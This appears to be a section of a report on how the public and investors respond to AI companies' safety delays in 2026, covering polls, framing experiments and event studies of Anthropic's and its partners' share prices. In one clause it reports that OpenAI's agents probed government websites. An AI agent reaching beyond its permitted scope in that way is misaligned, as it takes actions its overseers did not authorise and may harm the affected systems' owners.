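Race wording has less effect than politicians' confidence in it might suggest. Many Americans value their country's lead in AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* presents this as support for the White House's view of AI as a race. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the country to be the AI leader. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind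 China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, a majority had preferred them even if American companies became less competitive.

People can support a pause and still worry about losing the AI race. In Just Capital's poll, 40% said that losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused. Since 72% supported the pause, at least 12% of respondents held both views. A headline that presents a delay as a defeat may remind readers of a risk they already recognise without persuading them that it is too great. However, pollsters have tested the race and safety arguments together, while a news story may include only one.

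Many of these opinions probably rest on little knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,154 adults, 59% of whom said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average. Daily AI users were far more confident but scored only 49%. People who know little about a subject may be easier to sway with a new argument, though this survey did not test that.

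### Government limits and a company's own delay

A company cannot predict from public support for slowing AI how people will judge its own decision to slow down. Someone may want the law to restrain AI companies because they do not trust the companies to restrain themselves. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated.

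A few polls bear more directly on companies. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that only 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. This suggests that most would not blame a company for taking its time, but the poll measured a general attitude, not reactions to an actual delay that a rival could benefit from.

In a Just Capital survey, 51% of respondents said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, though only 18% said it would do so "a lot". Even among people who opposed a pause, 31% said it would increase their trust, so some people evidently respect a company for pausing without wanting it to pause. Among those who expected no change in their trust, 43% said a pause would not alter their distrust of AI, and 23% said they trusted AI anyway.

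These interviews took place on 18 August, the day OpenAI disclosed its first training pause. But the poll was about a hypothetical pause in AI development, not OpenAI's announcement, and people are often poor at predicting how an event would change their minds. The poll's report also does not make clear whether the pause would be voluntary, and respondents who imagined the government ordering it were not judging a company's restraint.

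Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that people across party lines praised Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute, but the question left out the Pentagon's argument. None of these pollsters asked whether OpenAI was right to pause its training, or whether people believed its reason for doing so.

### Experiments on fear and wording

Polls with different wording can get different answers, but the difference may also come from who was interviewed or what was in the news that week. An experiment removes that problem by giving different messages to randomly assigned groups at the same time.

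*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI narratives. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Across three studies in 2024, the researchers recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

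Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not influence the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

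Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, ratings of the impact of these harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third study.

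A company that cites catastrophic risk when it delays a model is therefore unlikely to make readers less concerned about deepfakes or unemployment. It may make them somewhat more afraid of catastrophe. But Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read risk headlines with people who saw none, so their results concern what a story is about rather than how it is framed. In the second study they also measured support for AI policies, the outcome most relevant to slower deployment, but the main article does not report whether the headlines changed it.

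Wording alone seems to have much less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested language that gives AI human characteristics. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. For example, models that "behave in ways" contrary to theory in one version "exhibit patterns" that challenge theory in the other. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages and then answered more questions. The researchers kept 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

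Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the wording had an effect and that it had none. When they combined both technologies, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. This suggests that critics of headlines in which a model "lied" or "cheated" may overestimate the immediate harm of the human-sounding verbs. But the researchers edited neutral explanations of technology, and an accusation of lying also changes what readers think happened.

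A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning the data were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI.

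The result on safety testing could matter for companies because they usually cite tests both when they hold back a model and when they release it. Alarming coverage might make readers more willing to accept the delay but less willing to believe that the model later became safe. But the evidence for this is weak. The researchers measured the change within the group that read the warnings without comparing it with the change in the other groups. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change.

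### Experiments that measured support for policy

A message can change what people believe about AI without changing much of what they want done about it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it consumes enormous amounts, and a control group read nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

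The negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of about 42 in the control group. This increase was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.027), but a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

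It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But neither had a commercial interest in AI, and a warning from a company that makes it could easily have a different effect. The two texts also gave different facts, so the result reflects the choice of facts as much as how they were presented.

Fear of unemployment may also increase support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which messages about AI replacing workers raised support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology. If knowledge similarly affects how people respond to safety news, an average effect could hide a strong reaction among some readers and none among others.

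The closest experiment on the race frame appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes. Researchers gave people short news articles about military AI. One quoted a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

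The call to stay ahead had little effect on opinions. The Musk article reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by an estimated 27%, but the Hawking article, which carried the same warning, had no clear effect. The difference might be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. None of the articles clearly increased support for cooperation with China.

This experiment cannot show how readers respond when they first encounter the race frame, because the researchers had told everyone, including the control group, that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The nationalist article could add only a little to that. The experiment was also about government military spending, and people who want to outspend China on weapons may not mind if OpenAI delays a chatbot by a month.

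### What ordinary news reading does

People in experiments read attentively because researchers pay them to. Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the task and had to pass a test on each article. At home, the same people might only glance at a headline and see others next to it that contradict it.

A Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), looked for effects under these ordinary conditions. It combined survey data on people's news exposure with a computer analysis of news content to examine whether coverage of ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. It found no clear sign of one in the news or among the public, and people's news exposure did not influence how they saw ChatGPT's impact on society.

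The result is a useful check on experiments, but it doesn't prove that coverage has no effect. People don't remember exactly how much news they follow, which makes real effects harder to detect. If nearly everyone hears the same message, from friends as well as the news, comparing heavy and light news readers won't reveal its influence. Someone's opinion of ChatGPT's impact on society is also different from their opinion of OpenAI's reasons for delaying a model.

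### Cynicism about politicians and suspicion of companies

Research on political news offers more direct evidence about stories that question motives. In the experiments behind *Spiral of Cynicism*, Cappella and Jamieson gave people news about a Philadelphia mayoral election and American health care reform. Versions that focused on the strategies of the people involved tended to make people more cynical than versions that focused on the issues. Alon Zoizner found in a meta-analysis of such studies, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), that strategic coverage increases cynicism and leaves people knowing less about the substance of politics.

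If this applies to AI companies, a headline such as "OpenAI blinks first" would make readers more suspicious of OpenAI and leave them knowing less about why it paused. This would require readers to judge chief executives roughly as they judge politicians, as people who claim to serve the public and might be pretending. They plausibly do so when a company says it wants AI to benefit humanity. Readers would also need to have some trust in the company beforehand, because those who already assume that companies act for profit may learn nothing from a story about commercial motives.

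Even then, the research would only be grounds to expect more cynicism. Because it is about elections, it can't show whether cynical readers want faster AI, slower AI or new laws.

Marketing researchers have studied how people react when a company does something apparently good. *Building Corporate Associations* (Ellen, Webb and Mohr, 2006) found that consumers responded well when they thought a company acted on its values. They also accepted ordinary business motives, such as winning customers, but responded badly when they thought the company was exploiting a cause or giving in to pressure from employees, shareholders or others.

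Readers might therefore give a company less credit for pausing training in 2026 if they learned that its staff had pushed it into doing so. Fear of losing staff was the best supported of the alternative explanations for that year's pauses.

Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) studied companies with bad reputations. In their experiments, good works improved a company's image when its motives seemed sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and damaged its image when the motives seemed insincere. Damage was most likely when the cause was closely connected to the company's business and people heard about the good works from the company itself.

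An AI company that announces it has protected the public from its own model closely fits that description. However, these researchers studied donations and similar good works, which cost a company money but leave its product on sale, while a delay withholds the product. Readers may find a delay a more convincing sacrifice, or they may be annoyed at having to wait. The findings also concern how consumers see a company, not what laws citizens want.

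### From a frame to an opinion

A news frame could change how dangerous people think a model is, how far they trust the company, or what they want governments to do, and these changes can affect one another. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. So were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a study in which people with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves.

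These are correlations, so they do not show that losing trust in a company makes someone want regulation. Someone who dislikes regulation on principle may say they trust companies because it fits that view.

| Possible effect | Evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Message changes perceived danger | Hoes and Gilardi | Experiments on AI headlines, but not on safety decisions |
| Message changes trust in the company | Research on politicians and on corporate good works | Experiments outside AI |
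| Message changes support for regulation | Brodeur and colleagues; Heinrich and Witko | Experiments on energy use and jobs |
| Greater perceived danger increases support for slowing AI | Bullock and colleagues | Correlation only |
| Lower trust in companies increases support for restrictions | Bullock and colleagues | Correlation only |

If the correlations reflect cause and effect, a cynical story could lower trust in voluntary restraint while increasing demand for laws. A reader who decides that OpenAI's pauses are for show might conclude that only the government can make the company stop. Most voters already prefer government standards to company ones, so such coverage would strengthen an existing preference.

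But the result should depend on what the story is cynical about. Marcus described the release of Claude Mythos Preview as "scare, hype, release", which suggests that the company exaggerated the danger. Readers who believe that may trust the company less but also worry less about AI, and these changes would push their support for regulation in opposite directions. Gizmodo accused AI companies of "paying lip service" to global rules, which casts doubt on whether they will act on the danger but not on the danger itself. That gives readers a much clearer reason to want a law.

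Distrust of the company could also reduce support for regulation. Critics of the July petition suspected that AI companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. A reader who agreed with them might oppose regulation because the companies had asked for it, even while thinking that AI is dangerous and its makers are untrustworthy.

Favourable coverage could also have opposing effects, because the prudence frame could make people more afraid of AI, which should increase demand for regulation, and more trusting of the company, which should reduce it. A company that handles a delay well might therefore persuade some people that it doesn't need regulating. The effect on trust is plausible, since about half of Americans in the Just Capital poll expected a pause to raise their trust in AI companies, but nobody has tracked people's views on regulation through an actual pause.

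### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test these effects by showing people reports of the same fictional delay. In every report, a company would postpone a model for a stated time after internal tests, while a rival continued. Only the headline and opening would differ, presenting the delay to one group as a sensible precaution, to another as a publicity stunt and to a third as a sign that the company was falling behind. A control group would read the facts alone.

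Researchers would then need to ask participants separately whether the model sounds dangerous, whether they believe the company's reason, whether the delay was right, and whether the law should require such delays. Polls usually combine these opinions. Asking again a week or two later would show whether any effect lasted.

A further version could test whether the truth of a company's safety claim matters as much as the claim itself. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with 401 Americans, varied both whether a company said it had used AI and whether it had. Researchers could use the same design for safety, telling some participants that outside testers had confirmed the danger and others that the testers had found nothing, to see whether suspicious headlines hurt honest companies as much as dishonest ones.

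The study would have to be large. Suppose 64% of people approve of the delay after reading the plain facts, and a hostile headline reduces that to 59%. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Testing all five frames against a control group would take about 9,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies.

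## How investors respond to news of safety delays

Share prices are another measure of how people respond to a safety delay. Unlike poll respondents, investors lose money if they misjudge the news. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed almost 16% higher. This is the most direct evidence so far of how the stock market responds to such a decision, but it comes from one company on one day in an unusually turbulent month.

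### How an event study works

An event study tests whether a share price moved around an announcement by more than the market's own movement explains. Researchers first estimate how the share normally behaves, often from several months of trading before the announcement. Alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market does not move. Beta (β) is how far it tends to move for each 1% move in the market. Whatever these two numbers fail to predict is the abnormal return:

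abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

If a share has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, the formula predicts a 1.5% fall when the market falls 1%. If the share actually falls 4%, the abnormal return is −4% − (−1.5%) = −2.5%, which is the part of the fall that the announcement might explain.

An abnormal return of −2.5% is more unusual for a stable share than for a volatile one. If a share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of 1%, a move this large would happen by chance on about one day in 80. If the standard deviation is 3%, it would happen on about two days in five, and the announcement might have had no effect.

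The method also needs a day without other important news, and it measures only the response to surprises. If investors already expected a delay, the share price will have changed before the company confirms the delay.

Even a well-controlled event study measures how investors respond to news, not how they respond to its framing. Axios published its "blinks first" headline on the day that OpenAI disclosed its first training pause. Any price move that day combines the reactions of investors who read OpenAI's statement, Axios or a more sympathetic report. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would need a report that changed the emphasis without adding facts and that appeared during trading hours, after investors had absorbed the announcement. Such reports are probably rare, because later reports usually add new facts.

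### Reactions before Anthropic's listing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares until Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so researchers studying earlier decisions have to use the share prices of partners and suppliers, or the prices that private investors paid.

Private valuations are a poor guide to investors' reactions because companies set them months apart. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion in June 2026, when it argued that the world should have the option to pause AI development. But according to R&D World, its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May. A valuation that reflects both cannot show what investors thought of the argument. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, react faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used them to estimate that Anthropic's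 value fell about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out. Nobody seems to have used them this way to study a safety decision.

Microsoft's shares fell about 1.7% on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board announced Sam Altman's dismissal shortly before the market closed. They rose about 2% on Monday, after Microsoft had offered Altman a job. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 0.1% and 0.7% on those two days. Assuming Microsoft's shares would otherwise have matched the index, their abnormal returns were roughly −1.8% and +1.3%, so investors reversed most of their first reaction within one trading day. They were probably judging whether Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's leaders and staff. The board had not given safety as its reason, so the episode is weak evidence of how investors respond to safety delays.

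OpenAI's employees had a more direct stake because they had been about to sell some of their shares. The deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after he returned. Staff who signed the letter demanding his reinstatement therefore had a financial reason to do so, though they may have had others.

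Investors' response to the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview would be hard to isolate even with perfect price data, because Anthropic revealed a powerful hacking tool and restricted it in the same April 2026 announcement. Whatever they thought of the restriction, investors might have sold a security company's shares because they feared the model would replace its products, or bought them because they expected more attacks and more customers.

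The market's response to OpenAI's delays is similarly hard to isolate because investors received several pieces of news close together, and nobody appears to have published an event study of the announcements. On 7 August, investors learned both that Astra might have dangerous hacking ability, which suggests a very capable model, and that it would arrive late. The 18 August announcement covered one pause that had ended and another that was continuing. When OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, investors had already had a weekend to consider the company's second training pause and the news that its agents had probed government websites.

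Commercial news about OpenAI has moved other companies' shares. On 28 April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue, and that its finance chief had warned colleagues about paying for computing power. The Star-Telegram's *One OpenAI report just gut-punched the entire AI trade* reports that shares fell across the industry, with the chipmaker AMD down 5.5% and the chip designer Arm down 7.4%.

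The table compares that day with 8 September, five days after OpenAI released Astra. The September figures come from *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

| Company | Link to OpenAI | 28 April, after the report of missed targets | 8 September, after Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Owns about 11% to 13% of it | Down as much as 11% | Up 2% |
| Oracle | Has a $300 billion cloud contract with it | Down more than 4% | Up |
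| CoreWeave | Rents it computing power | Down 3.5% | Up 15% |
| Nvidia | Supplies its chips | Down 3.3% | Down 2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave are the companies most exposed to OpenAI. He considers Nvidia a poor gauge because traders sell it to buy other AI shares. A researcher who looked only at Nvidia after a safety delay could therefore easily miss the effect or find a false one.

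Investors also disagreed about the April report. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told CNBC that it was "largely a rehash" and that OpenAI was losing customers to competitors, which is bad for OpenAI but not for the whole industry. Fund managers who own AI shares have an interest in playing down bad news, but Belton's distinction is fair. It applies to delays too, since a pause at one company may send its customers to another.

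A missed sales target should hurt a company's value more than a short delay, because a delay postpones income, while a missed target can mean that the income will never arrive. Suppose investors value a company by its future income, discounted by 10% for each year they have to wait. Delaying all of that income by six weeks lowers the company's value by 1 − 1.10^(−6/52), or about 1.1%. For Astra's 27-day delay, the loss is about 0.7%. This calculation leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay, which could make the loss much larger, and any disaster that the delay prevents, which could turn it into a gain.

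Some economists prefer to look at interest rates. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that shares "reflect many different things", whereas real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to speed up economic growth. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have instead fallen around major model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests disappointment with the models. Researchers could apply the same method to delays, but a few weeks' wait at one company would hardly change economic growth, so yields might not move even if investors cared about the delay.

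### The sell-off of November 2026

Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the Dow Jones index fell 1,100 points, according to Dittman (2026) in *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%*.

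The next day, Friday 20 November, Nvidia fell 14%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3%, and Anthropic lost 8.5%. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, described several causes that had built up together:

- Lenders were tightening credit, and investors doubted that AI companies could keep up their spending.
- A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left its leadership uncertain.
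- Reuters reported that day that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting.
- Voters in the midterm elections had backed moratoriums on new data centres.

华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, also found no single cause. Its further explanations were fears of higher interest rates and a rush to sell investments that too many people held. A day earlier, traders had put the chance of an American rate rise in December at 94%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026).

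None of these causes was a safety delay. If OpenAI had announced another training pause that morning, the headline "AI shares plunge after OpenAI pause" would have had the order of events right but would almost certainly have suggested the wrong cause. Someone running an event study could make the same mistake, because so much of the bad news concerned AI in particular that shares in OpenAI's partners might well have fallen further than their usual relationship with the market predicted.

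Even without a safety story, commentators attributed the fall to Anthropic. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the financial company Nationwide, told Axios that the slide in Anthropic's shares had dragged "the broader AI ecosystem lower". The figures are at least as consistent with the wider market having pulled Anthropic's shares down. With an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, the Nasdaq's fall alone predicts a drop of about 8% in Anthropic's shares, close to the 8.5% they lost.

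### The report that staff feared their own models

On Tuesday 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and accepted that it might slow down or hold models back.

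24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), written for investors, presented the news as a threat to profits. It argued that withheld models earn nothing and that the shares of chip suppliers and data-centre builders are "priced on the assumption that frontier capability keeps shipping on schedule". It added that markets had so far reacted little to safety concerns. A post about the Axios report was circulating by 8:41 a.m. New York time, 49 minutes before trading began.

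AI shares then fell on Tuesday. Anthropic dropped below its offering price during the day, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026), and finished sharply lower. The safety delay is not needed to explain the fall, which followed a jump on Monday. Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, wrote that Monday's surge had "quickly fizzled", and CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) referred to "lingering questions over the AI boom".

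A little more evidence comes from the following day, when shares in AI infrastructure companies kept falling while Anthropic's closed higher (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). That fall fits the theory that investors feared fewer new models, but infrastructure shares had been sinking since October. Anthropic, whose own employees were among those raising the alarm, recovered first, which is hard to explain if investors had concluded on Tuesday that it would soon have nothing new to sell.

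A better test would use minute-by-minute prices, because daily closing prices cannot separate the effect of the Axios story from everything else that happened that day. If Anthropic's shares fell in early trading just after the story appeared, and Nvidia's did not, the story would be a plausible cause.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, investors got their first chance to respond directly to a safety delay at Anthropic. Dario Amodei wrote that the company was delaying the start of its next model's training to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He described the decision as proactive, not a response to any incident.

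Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The next table compares that day with two others, using the same α of 0 and β of 1.5. The figures for 27 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

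| Date | Safety delay announced? | Anthropic | Nasdaq | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | No | −8.5% | −5.3% | −0.6% |
| 27 November | No | +11.0% | +2.3% | +7.5% |
| 30 November | Yes | +15.9% | +1.4% | +13.7% |

The β of 1.5 is an assumption, because Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate β. The choice matters less on 30 November than on the other days. The Nasdaq's rise alone could explain Anthropic's that day only if β were about 11, which is not believable, so something other than the general market lifted the shares.

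The delay may not have caused this move. On the previous trading day, before the delay was announced, the shares had gained 7.5% more than the formula predicts. Unless the news had leaked, the shares were moving this much that week for other reasons, perhaps because investors thought the price had fallen too far.

More than half of Monday's rise came after the opening jump, when a further gain of about 8% took it from +7% to +15.9%. Investors usually react to public news within minutes, although some may have needed longer to read an essay of more than 4,000 words. The opening jump is therefore the part most likely to reflect the announcement, but it also includes the effect of everything else investors had learned over the weekend.

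Investors had a good deal of news to react to. Rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts considered them overblown, but a trader who believed them might have bought the shares as a bet on a very powerful model. During the day, Alphabet rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised its Gemini Neon model. The memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix gained more than 6%. Among security companies, Palo Alto Networks gained about 10% and CrowdStrike about 8%. Economic data were also better than expected.

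In his essay, Amodei also asked for laws that would require outside testing and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. Investors might prefer rules that slowed every company to a delay at Anthropic alone.

Reporters implied different causes for the same rise in Anthropic's share price. Nolan's headline ended "but its shares jump on the news". "On the news" presents the delay as the cause, and "but" implies that a delay should be bad for shareholders. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported the jump and, in the next sentence, the delay, without saying that one caused the other. Xinhua put Anthropic's rise in the same sentence as the Jefferies note about Alphabet and did not connect it to the delay, so its explanation gave readers no reason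 to think that investors had rewarded caution.

Nolan's article is timestamped 10:33 a.m., about an hour after trading began, so its framing cannot have caused the opening jump it describes. This is one of the few cases in the evidence where it is clear whether the framing or the price change came first.

The result counts against a strong form of the claim that investors punish safety. If investors had thought a six-week delay would reduce Anthropic's value by a tenth, the drop would probably have been visible even on such a busy day, but the 1.1% loss estimated earlier would not have been. If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5% a day, which seems modest for that month, researchers would need about 160 similar delays for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect that small.

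### Late products and recalls in other industries

Research on other products would have led investors to expect a fall in market value. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) found that companies lost an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced that a new product would be late. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) found that companies that acted proactively in consumer product recalls lost more value than those that responded more passively, possibly because investors took early action as a sign that the problem was expensive.

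The recall finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that markets reward openness about danger. But a recall concerns a product that customers already own, which the company usually has to repair or replace. Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet trained and kept selling its existing ones. A late product also normally suggests that the engineers are struggling, whereas delaying a model because it is dangerous suggests to investors that the technology works. The average loss of 5.25% may therefore be a better guide to delays caused by poor performance than to delays for safety.

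### Cost, risk control or selling point

Few investors have said publicly what they think of safety delays. Anthropic's share-sale documents come closest to an open discussion, though the company wrote them to sell shares and protect itself from lawsuits.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes safety as a possible cost. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company tied its success largely to having the best frontier models and admitted that this could conflict with its safety practices. Anthropic has also taken on about $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. It would still owe those payments during a delay, although it could use some of the idle computing power to serve existing customers. Refusing a customer can also be expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*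 (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other buyers to postpone purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic was under visible commercial pressure before its listing. On 1 September, it released updated models with fewer safety interventions after customers complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The company said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Later that month, a week after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the company was considering a new release before its IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum. Reducing false alarms can improve safety engineering, and a company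 can release one model while slowing work on the next. But neither report suggests that Anthropic expected new shareholders to pay extra for caution.

The same documents also give shareholders a reason to want delays. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A six-week delay that costs 1.1% of the company's value pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a company-destroying accident by more than 1.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's delay does that. The warnings are only weak evidence that the company will be careful, because a business selling shares has good legal reasons to disclose every danger it can think of.

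Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the filing. He thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to "pay real costs for safety", and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He wants AI companies to take more precautions, so he was looking for signs of weakness. His conclusion was too strong, because five weeks later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for competitors. But he also noted that the filing presents AI that helps build its successors as essential to the business, and Amodei now wants to limit that process.

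Anthropic does use safety as a selling point in one respect, its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls this structure consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because of this structure. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It did not yet know whether the founders would keep control or what would happen to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's mission.

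According to the filing, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the trust can appoint a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the people who ordered a delay, though they can sell their shares if they dislike it.

Everyone who bought Anthropic's shares had access to a prospectus that described a company with a duty to consider more than profit. Investors who strongly objected to that had probably stayed away, so the price on 30 November may have been set by people who were unusually tolerant of a safety delay. Shareholders in a company that had made no such promise could react quite differently.
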